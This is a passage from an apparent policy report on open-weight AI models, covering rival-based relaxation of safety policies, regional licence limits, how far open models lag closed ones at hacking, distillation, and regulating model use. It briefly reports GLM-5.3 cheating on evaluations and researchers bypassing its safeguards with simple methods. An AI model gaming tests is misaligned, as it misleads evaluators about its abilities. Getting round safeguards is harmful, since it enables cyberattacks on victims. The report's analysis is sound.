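| Google DeepMind | It may lower security if similar public models have weaker security |
| Meta | A model counts as "critical" only if the harm would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It compares a model with existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It compares a model with public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

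Meta's test is the most easily weakened by earlier releases. On a literal reading, once one downloadable model makes an attack possible, an equally capable second model could never count as critical, because the attack could happen without it. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism when the company published it in April 2025. The clause does have limits, since OpenAI promised to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce any relaxation, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

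Anthropic's policy, rewritten in February 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others do not. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It does promise to delay its most capable models until they meet a high standard if it has a clear lead or if every competitor at that level has strong protections, though one careless competitor could be enough to end the second promise.

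Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky points out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that earlier versions of the policy also allowed the company to drop commitments that rivals did not share. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI welcomed the new version's greater honesty but worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Being allowed to relax its rules because of a rival doesn't prove that a company has done so. *Silent Revision* (2026) records a developer changing its response to high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but the change-log entry it quotes doesn't include a reason. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is better evidence that comparison with other available models matters, since the company judged the danger partly by what people could already download.

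### Meta keeps some models out of Europe

To publish weights while avoiding some of the legal risk in Europe, Meta announced in 2024 that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, "but not in the EU". It blamed unpredictable regulation. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* identified that regulation as privacy rules, so the decision is weak evidence about the AI Act.

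Meta enforced the decision through its licence. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* denies people who live in the EU and companies based there the right to use multimodal models, and the licences for Llama 3.2 and 3.3 had the same clause. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* notes that Hugging Face also blocked people in the EU from downloading the Llama 3.2 multimodal models. The clause did not affect text-only models. When a Hugging Face user asked in ptrdvn's *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* about the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, Meta replied that this model handled only text.

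The restriction has large exceptions. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an American company can build a product with these models, sell it to Europeans and have staff in its European offices work on it. A French company can't build the same product, so the clause puts European developers at a disadvantage, but it does little to keep the models away from European users.

In Siegmann and Anderljung's terms, Meta partly left the EU market instead of complying. This cost Meta little money because it wasn't selling access to Llama and could vary the licence without training a separate European model. The case is evidence against a strong Brussels effect, but Meta didn't move to a more lenient country either.

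There is less evidence that the AI Act has delayed or changed an open release. Mistral signed the code of practice and Meta refused, yet both have continued to publish weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day it had promised, three months after the Commission gained the power to fine developers. The Act may still have led these companies to test more thoroughly.

### Did users turn to Chinese models after June 2026?

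The US order against Anthropic's models gave foreign customers a reason to look for suppliers that the US government could not cut off. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reported that the four most used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, all came from Chinese companies. Shares in Z.ai rose by more than 30% on the first trading day after the order.

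Neither figure shows that the order caused customers to switch. The OpenRouter ranking covered the previous week, and Anthropic announced the order only that Friday, so most of the use came before the announcement. Z.ai had just released GLM 5.2, which could also explain why its shares rose. Price was another reason to choose Chinese models. A million tokens (word fragments) of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5.

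Analysts told Gordon they expected the order to help Chinese open-weight models, but they also mentioned Mistral, the Canadian developer Cohere and new national models as alternatives. Japan suggested it might use OpenAI's models for cyber defence, which would replace one closed American supplier with another. The order probably made some customers more interested in weights they could keep, but these early reports don't show whether many switched permanently.

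### Market access as leverage

The United States could try to create a Washington effect. Just Security proposes letting companies offer a highly capable model on the US market only after it passes tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The rule would cover open and closed models from every country, and the government could withdraw a model if later tests found a new danger. MacCarthy adds that exempting open-weight models gives away leverage the United States could use in safety talks with China.

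The leverage of a strict American rule depends on how much the developer expects to earn from Americans. Suppose a new model would bring in $200 million a year, including $60 million from the United States, and an American testing requirement would delay its release everywhere by a month. Waiting would cost the developer about $17 million, which is less than it would lose by giving up the American market. If it expected only $10 million from the United States, it would do better to publish immediately and give up that market.

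Moonshot could lose business if the United States banned American cloud companies from offering its models, because large companies need its agreement to sell access to Kimi K3. DeepSeek would lose less, because its MIT licence lets those companies offer its models without paying, though it might still lose customers for its own hosted access. IFM is publicly funded and doesn't depend on American sales, so the United States has more influence over it through the supply of chips.

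Developers that don't earn money directly from Americans may still value their attention. Z.ai has said that it publishes weights partly to enter the American market, and a ban on its models would defeat that purpose. American developers outside the company might also stop improving a model their own companies could not use. A company that hopes to sell something later might follow American rules to avoid these losses, but they would matter less to one that publishes for prestige or to help domestic users.

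The timing of the test matters even more, because a test can prevent a dangerous release only if it happens beforehand. NIST, the US government's standards agency, has already made a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3, which Just Security cites as evidence that such reviews are feasible. But a foreign developer that doesn't want to sell in the United States has no reason to give the agency access before release.

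A developer could also copy Meta's approach by publishing the weights under a licence that excludes Americans, then applying for US approval later. This would keep American sales possible without delaying the release elsewhere, and Americans could still get copies from abroad. To prevent this, the law would have to deny market access to any model that its developer published anywhere before the test. Companies with American customers would then have a reason to wait, but the rule would not stop a developer willing to give up the American market.

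Governments could apply milder pressure through their own purchases. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* suggests that European public bodies should favour models that have demonstrated safety evaluations over equally capable models that don't. EU public procurement is worth about €2 trillion a year, although AI accounts for only part of it. The preference would give developers that want those contracts a reason to test their models, but a developer that only published the weights could ignore it.

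## How much time does the gap between open and closed models buy?

Even if the most lenient country decides which models everyone can download, that may matter little, because open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones. By the time a developer publishes an open-weight model that is good at hacking, a closed model has usually had the same ability for months. Defenders who used the closed model during those months could have fixed vulnerabilities that the open one could be used to exploit.

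How convincing this argument is depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones and what defenders can finish in that time. Most estimates from 2026 put the lag between two and seven months. That is enough time to test a model or fix hundreds of flaws in a web browser, but not to update every neglected computer that an attacker might reach.

### Matching dates at equal scores

To measure the lag, researchers take an open-weight model's score on some test and look for the first closed model that scored at least as high. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as

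lag = D − T,

where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model reached its score.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 337 on an index that Raschka used to compare models over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. The lag at release matters most to defenders, because it is how long they had to prepare before anyone could download the model.

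How much more the best closed model can do than an open model a few months behind depends on how fast the frontier is moving. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of the hacking tasks frontier models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Length here means the time a human expert would take. At that rate, a model four months behind could manage tasks about 55% as long as the frontier model's, and a model seven months behind about 36%. Newer closed models have since improved faster than the estimate implied.

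### The estimates for 2026

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

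The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and because poor planning as well as poor hacking can stop a model.

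Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the frontier. AISI tested it in July with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

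The two institutes also asked K3 to build working attacks for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, whereas the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that it could build complete attacks without human help, about five months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Lee and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, which has no such interest, found a slightly longer lag in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. They ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch's index of hacking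 ability.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) averaged the lag in general ability for the best open-weight models since January. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about level overall with GPT-5.2, released in December. In hacking, it was about level with the more recent Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
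|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Best models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Building complete attacks | About 5 months |
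| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | General | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days |

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimates of the lag in hacking fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch's general estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Raschka's figures for individual releases were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

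### What distorts the figures

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public tests with eight whose questions are private and so harder to prepare for. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. The tests also measured different skills, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

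A model can also cheat during a test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 doing so in some of its evaluations. An evaluator who doesn't check how a model reached its answers may give it credit for ability it lacks.

Other errors make the lag look too long. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Someone who downloads a model can spend months improving it with better prompts, better tools and further training.

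The gap also varies by ability, so no single figure describes it well. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, yet it failed completely at the hardest stage of building browser attacks. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, while Epoch's estimates suggest that open-weight models in general are further behind in hacking. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. In biology, the lag may be much shorter or nonexistent, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss came very close to the company's best closed model on a test of biological knowledge.

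Most of these comparisons start from the day a closed model became available. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap in ability is probably longer. But a private model doesn't help anyone else prepare unless its developer shares access or warns people about what it found.

### How much of the narrowing comes from distillation?

A developer can catch up faster by training its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models in an advisory issued on 8 September 2026, according to The Next Web. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models.

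Accounts differ on how much distillation explains the narrowing gap. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official described it as Washington's main explanation, while two unnamed people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as standard practice.

Observers also disagree about whether distilled models are as good as they look. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can appear comparable on selected tests. If so, the real lag is longer than many tests suggest. Kimi K3's results fit this view, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible reason for the model's weakness at building attacks. But Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese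 models are sometimes better even if distilled*, argues that the White House's claim no longer holds consistently, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1, which critics allege Z.ai distilled from Claude Opus 4.6.

GLM-5.3 is better evidence that distillation isn't the whole explanation. Z.ai trained it to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A model trained this way can learn from whether its attempts succeed, without copying a stronger model's answers. Z.ai may have used both methods, and outsiders can't separate their effects without seeing the training data.

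How Chinese developers keep up affects what could lengthen the lag. If they rely mostly on distillation, American companies could slow them by blocking accounts that collect answers in bulk or by limiting who can use a new model, though limiting access would also keep the model from some defenders. If they rely mostly on practice and their own research, such measures would add little to the lag, and limits on chips would matter more.

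### What defenders can finish in time

Testing is the quickest task. AISI and CAISI published their first results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after hosted access opened and four days before Moonshot released the weights, although they had time for only a few tests. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while selected security partners examined the model. Defenders can learn from such tests what to expect, but they still have to make the repairs.

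Finding flaws can also go quickly. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before a comparable open-weight model existed. With the model's help, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

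A fix doesn't protect users until they install it, and it can help attackers in the meantime. Mozilla ordinarily keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after an update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. But Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can see a repair before the finished update reaches users and work backwards from it to the flaw.

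Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an open-weight model could exploit this delay. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. A user who visited one of its web pages could lose files from their computer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that the model worked without human input, but that the researchers couldn't repeat the result with Chrome. The researchers ran the experiment offline, so it doesn't show how often real attacks would succeed. Still, a company that uses AI to find more flaws also publishes more fixes for attackers to study, so it has to deliver its updates faster.

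Firefox is also an easy case, because Mozilla has a professional security team and can send updates automatically. Many organisations run old software that nobody maintains, or machines they can't switch off for repairs. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both are probably right about different victims, because a shared defence spreads quickly among organisations that install it.

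Signs of strain had appeared by October 2026, when a series of serious software flaws, including some in GitLab, came to light within weeks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system is working, but expects discoveries of flaws to keep rising for a long time before they level off. Defenders and closed models may have found many of these flaws, so their discovery doesn't show how much harm open-weight models caused.

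Replacing weak cryptography takes longer still. In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. The companies withheld the details and saw no immediate threat to the public. Both brought forward their switch to newer standards to the first half of 2027, but it could still take them seven months. Most organisations have less expertise and will probably need more time, so many would be unprepared if an open-weight model rediscovered the weaknesses after a typical lag.

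Biological defences depend on slower institutions. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genes of dangerous viruses and bacteria, and refuse suspicious requests. This would make a model's instructions less useful to someone with no other source of the DNA. But the US government first issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010, and the White House didn't tell recipients of federal research money to buy from companies that screen until 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. A few months' warning could help a company improve its screening software, but probably wouldn't give governments enough time to require every supplier in the world to screen.

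### The delay set by hardware

A very large open-weight model gives defenders some extra time against people who want to run it on their own computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), so people without a data centre have to wait for a smaller model of similar ability.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year (*Open-weight models*). If the first open-weight model to match the frontier arrives after four months, the smaller one could follow up to eight months later. Defenders would then have at most a year in total before the ability reaches home computers.

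The hardware delay may now be much shorter. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot trained K3 to work with four-bit weights from the second stage of training onwards. K3 therefore avoids the quality loss that often comes from compressing a finished model, and users don't have to wait for someone to produce a good compressed version.

Z.ai shortened the delay further by publishing a small version of its own model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At half a byte per parameter, its weights need 160 gigabytes, which some expensive desktop computers can hold in memory. *a year to fix security*, a personal blog post, claims that almost anyone with some savings can run the model day and night, which is plausible for someone prepared to spend thousands of dollars. The post also claims that the model can carry out attacks with very little human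 involvement. That claim needs more testing, because a smaller model often loses some of the larger one's skill.

People who rent computing power avoid this delay, and renting can be cheap. AISI estimated that a long attempt (100 million tokens) at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched them against.

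### When a lag protects and when it only postpones

A lag protects people if they can finish a lasting repair before the weights come out. Suppose that an open-weight model arrives L months after its closed equal, that a defender gets access to the closed model after a months, and that the defence then takes d months. The defender will be exposed for

d + a − L months,

or not at all if that number is zero or less.

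If open models lag closed ones by five months, an organisation that has access from the start and needs four months for repairs finishes in time. One that waits two months for access and then takes the same four months is exposed for a month. A hospital that waits two months and needs a year to replace its equipment is exposed for nine. Limited releases such as Mythos Preview's therefore help the selected defenders most. Other organisations benefit when those defenders repair widely used software, but not if their own weaknesses are in old or unusual systems.

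The calculation also assumes that the closed model's safeguards will prevent misuse until the open one appears. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple methods that failed against protected Claude models. If attackers find a better method that works on Claude, they won't have to wait for the open model, and the gap will provide less time than the published lag suggests.

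When a danger has no lasting fix, a lag mostly postpones the harm. A seven-month wait before anyone can download a model that helps make a new virus still helps, because it removes seven months of risk and gives scientists time to work on vaccines and detection. But a person who wants to cause a pandemic can wait, and the published model will remain available for years.

Defenders also have to repeat the work. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days after K3, and the newer model did far better on Moonshot's own hacking test. Repairs against K3 may still block the newer model, but a better model can find flaws that its predecessor missed. If each round of repairs takes six months and a much stronger open-weight model appears every three or four months, defenders fall further behind even with a head start on each model.

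Defenders have a head start only while closed models lead, and closed models no longer clearly lead in software engineering. If an open-weight model were the first to reach some dangerous ability, attackers and defenders would get it on the same day, unless a government or the developer delayed the release. Z.ai's two-week pause added about a tenth to a five-month lag, but if there were no lag, a pause of that length would give defenders only two weeks.

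## Can each country regulate the use of models instead of their release?

A country can control much of what businesses and individuals inside its borders do with AI models, including models released in another country. Laws on use work well against organisations the country can identify and fine, but badly against attackers abroad. For a harm as large as a pandemic, punishment also comes too late.

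Even with these limits, laws on use are the main reason to doubt that the most lenient release rule decides for every country.

### The argument for regulating use

In *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software*, Ostrowski (2024) prefers rules on the deployment of AI models to rules on their development. Ostrowski wrote the paper for the Abundance Institute, an American nonprofit that promotes new technologies. Suppose a charity wants to publish a model that generates images. Rules on development might require it to get a licence or pay for an audit first. Rules on deployment would let the charity publish freely and punish anyone who used the model to make sexual images of a real person without consent.

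Many everyday harms from AI happen in the country where someone uses the model. If a landlord in Milan screens tenants with a biased model, the landlord, the tenants and the courts are all in Italy. Italy can act without any other government's agreement, whether the weights came from Hangzhou or Paris. Regulating use also lets countries that disagree about what people should do with AI forbid different uses.

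Rules on use spare researchers, who harm nobody by studying a model, and small developers. Microsoft once proposed that AI companies check their customers' identities, but small developers couldn't do this because they don't know who downloads their weights. Hugging Face's Clem Delangue compared a licence to train models to "a license to write code". Ostrowski expects that only large companies could afford to comply with such requirements. With fewer competitors, those companies might hold back inventions that threatened their own products, as the electronics company RCA did with FM radio.

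Ostrowski also accepts that without an international agreement, technology developed abroad "will inevitably spread to the US". This is close to the claim about lenient countries, but Ostrowski treats it as a reason to regulate how people use the models.

Ostrowski's argument rests partly on a comparison with social media platforms, which are mostly not liable for what their users post under a US law known as Section 230. Ostrowski wants similar treatment for model developers. But a platform can delete a post, close an account and give its records to the police, while a developer can't delete a downloaded copy, cut off its user or supply records of how it was used. Ostrowski mentions researchers who got a drug-design model to propose 40,000 potentially lethal molecules, but discusses in detail only deepfakes and fraud, for which the argument is much easier to make.

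### Laws that already regulate use

China's 2023 measures on generative AI make companies responsible for the output of services they offer to the public, and require them to stop illegal output. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. It can also arrange for providers to block foreign services that break the rules. China can therefore let Moonshot publish a model worldwide and still control the output of public chatbots built on it in China.

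The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, as well as on developers. An employer that screens job applicants with AI must follow the supplier's instructions, assign a trained person to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A company that publishes a deepfake must normally disclose that it is artificial. These duties start on different dates. Formally, they also apply to deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

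In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Both rules apply regardless of which model made the image or who published the weights.

A British bill introduced in February 2025 makes it an offence to possess, make or distribute an AI tool for generating child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. This is close to a release rule because it covers people who share such a tool. But the offence applies only to tools that somebody made or adapted for that purpose. It would cover a person who retrained a general image model for abuse and shared the result, but not the model's original developer.

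### Who is responsible for an altered model?

People often change a model before they use it, so the law has to specify when they take over the developer's duties. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

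Hardly any fine-tuning comes near that amount. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of it, so someone who publishes an unrestricted version of GLM-5.3 would probably not have a developer's duties under the AI Act. The rule is based on how much work a change took, which can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

Companies that build products on open-weight models face more legal risk. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People injured by defective software can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity, but a company that puts such software into a commercial product can still be liable for the software's defects.

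*Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, warns businesses that if they run an open-weight model themselves, they are responsible for security, monitoring and filters. The developer may not have promised to cover their losses. Businesses therefore have good reason to choose a model carefully, though they may know much less about its flaws than the developer does.

### Italy's action against DeepSeek

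DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. The consumer group Altroconsumo soon complained about it to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority (D'Ottavio, *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*). On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied the next day that they didn't operate in Italy, that EU data protection law didn't apply to them, and that they had removed the app from Italian app stores.

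On 30 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists failings that include providing a privacy policy only in English, storing data in China and having no representative in the EU.

DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores before the order, so new users could no longer get it. Reuters' *DeepSeek cannot be accessed on Apple and Google app stores in Italy* reported that the app still seemed to work for people who had already installed it. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* later found that both the installed app and the website still worked. The Garante had written to an association of internet providers about the offence but had no power to make them block the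 site. Italian law allows such blocks for pirated football and illegal betting, but not for privacy breaches.

The order was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026). In Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content in June 2025, but neither company removed it.

South Korea had much more success with DeepSeek, which withdrew its app there in February 2025, gave users a way to keep their prompts out of training, and stopped new transfers of prompts to another Chinese company. It resumed service after ten weeks. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's record, which included ordering a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. They also think DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than any single European one.

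Another Italian authority, AGCM, got DeepSeek to cooperate by asking for less. *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (AGCM, 2026) reports that the company agreed to show permanent warnings in Italian that its answers may be false. The lawyers' network GALA dates the decision to December 2025 and adds that DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out its promises, which included translating its terms of service. AGCM was therefore improving the chatbot for Italian users even though another authority had forbidden DeepSeek to handle their data.

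Both authorities used older laws on privacy and consumer protection. BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025) notes that the AI Act would not have required DeepSeek to warn users about false answers. This supports Ostrowski's view that existing law covers many harms from AI.

None of these measures affected the weights. The Garante's order covers personal data that passes through DeepSeek's service, so people in Italy could still download and run the R1 model. The full model was too large for a consumer laptop, as Fortune (2025) noted, but DeepSeek had also published smaller versions that people could run at home. The model's licence let other companies host R1, and Microsoft had just announced that it would, according to Techdirt's *DeepSeek App Blocked In Italy After Privacy Complaint Under EU’s GDPR*. The supplier directory EUrouter lists an Italian company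 that offers a later model, DeepSeek-OCR 2, from data centres in Italy.

Worldwide downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release. That figure doesn't show how many people in Italy downloaded them. Christakis and Raj found that use of DeepSeek stayed low in Europe and North America. Regulators may have contributed to the low use, but people there also had many other chatbots to choose from.

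The Garante objected to what DeepSeek did with people's data, and someone who runs R1 on a computer in Rome sends no data to China. So the free availability of the weights doesn't mean that the order failed. It gave Italians a way to use the model that avoided most of the problem. Techdirt points out that DeepSeek has not disclosed its training data, and that people might still be able to extract personal information from the model. If the Garante had objected to something R1 could do, such as writing malicious code, action against the app would have achieved very little, because people could get the same ability from a local copy.

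### Four factors for choosing between liability and regulation

The American economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell studied a general version of this problem in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). The paper compares liability, under which people may act as they like but must pay for the harm they cause, with safety regulation, under which the state sets rules that people must follow beforehand. It identifies four factors that determine which works better.

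Liability has an advantage over regulation when the people who create a risk know more about it than the government, because they can choose the most effective precautions. It loses that advantage if they can't pay for all the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit. Liability also tends to cost less to administer, because courts deal with a risk only after someone suffers harm, whereas a regulator has to check everyone, including the many who would never cause any.

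A small calculation shows how limited assets and the chance of escape weaken liability. Suppose a precaution lowers the probability of an accident by an amount r, the accident would cause harm H, the company has assets A, and a victim who suffers harm succeeds in suing with probability q. The precaution is worth r × H to society, but it saves the company only

r × q × (the smaller of H and A).

If the precaution lowers the probability of a $100 million harm from 2% to 1%, society gains $1 million on average. A company with $10 million in assets and a 50% chance of escaping a lawsuit gains only $50,000, so it would not spend $200,000 on the precaution, even though society would gain five times that amount.

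Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who cannot pay from those who never come to court. The two problems need different remedies. A government can require the operator of a risky AI service to buy insurance, so that victims get paid even if the operator has no money. Insurance doesn't help against someone who runs a downloaded model anonymously, because nobody would make that person buy it.

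A company that runs a service under its own name is easier to hold responsible, even when it is based abroad. In July 2026 the Garante fined the American operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, €158,000 for breaching data protection law, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. The Garante also found weaknesses in the service's protections for minors.

Shavell's choice between liability and regulation is separate from the choice between regulating use and regulating release. For example, a financial regulator can require a bank to test its chatbot before customers use it. This regulates use in advance without restricting who may publish weights. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that combining liability and regulation is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge and some who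 cause harm escape liability.

### A deepfake service, a bank, a hacker and a pathogen

The table applies the four factors to harms that people could cause with an open-weight model.

| Case | Who knows the risk? | Can the injurer pay? | Can the injurer escape suit? | Administrative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake service | Mainly the service | Often only in part | Easily, if anonymous or abroad | High, because there are many small cases |
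| Bank's chatbot | The bank knows its customers, the developer knows the model | Usually | Rarely | Low, because banks already have supervisors |
| Foreign cyberattack | The attacker, and partly the victim | Perhaps, but courts can't reach the money | Usually | High, because investigators must trace the attacker |
| Engineered pathogen | Specialists, some governments and partly the developer | No | Often | Very high if the state has to watch every user |

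For deepfakes, Ostrowski applies the principle from accident law that the person who can prevent the harm most cheaply should bear the cost. If a criminal clones someone's voice to trick that person's family into sending money, the company that sells the cloning service can check its customers and scan what they make. If the criminal tries to trick a bank, the bank can prevent the harm more easily, because it only has to confirm that the caller is its customer. Ostrowski argues that a developer of open models can't easily take either precaution. That is true after release, but only the developer can keep dangerous material out of the original training data.

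National law can do a lot about deepfakes when the victim and the culprit live in the same country. Since autumn 2025, people in Italy who cause harm by spreading deepfakes have faced one to five years in prison. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy* reports that the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, referred 65 suspected crimes to prosecutors in 2025, up from 16 the year before, and that 54 of them involved sexual images or videos shared without consent. The figures don't separate AI fakes from real recordings. A foreign service with no assets in Italy would be much harder to punish, and someone who makes fakes at home may escape notice until they share one.

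The bank's chatbot is the easiest case. A bank has money, a licence it could lose and an address where customers can sue it. Courts have also been unwilling to let companies blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot, just as it was for the rest of its website, and ordered it to pay a customer about C$812 because the chatbot had given wrong information about a discount. The result should be the same for a bank that downloads its model from China, so the bank's home country has little need to influence Chinese release rules.

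Regulating use is harder when a model is used in one country to cause harm in another. Hackers in one country might run GLM-5.3 on rented machines in a second country and lock the files of a hospital in a third. The hospital's government has authority where the harm occurs but not where the hackers used the model. Attacking a hospital's computers is already a crime in most countries, so a new law against doing it with AI would add little. Whether the hackers are punished depends mainly on whether their own government will prosecute or extradite them. Other countries' safety therefore depends partly on the country with the weakest policing, as well as the one with the most lenient release rule.

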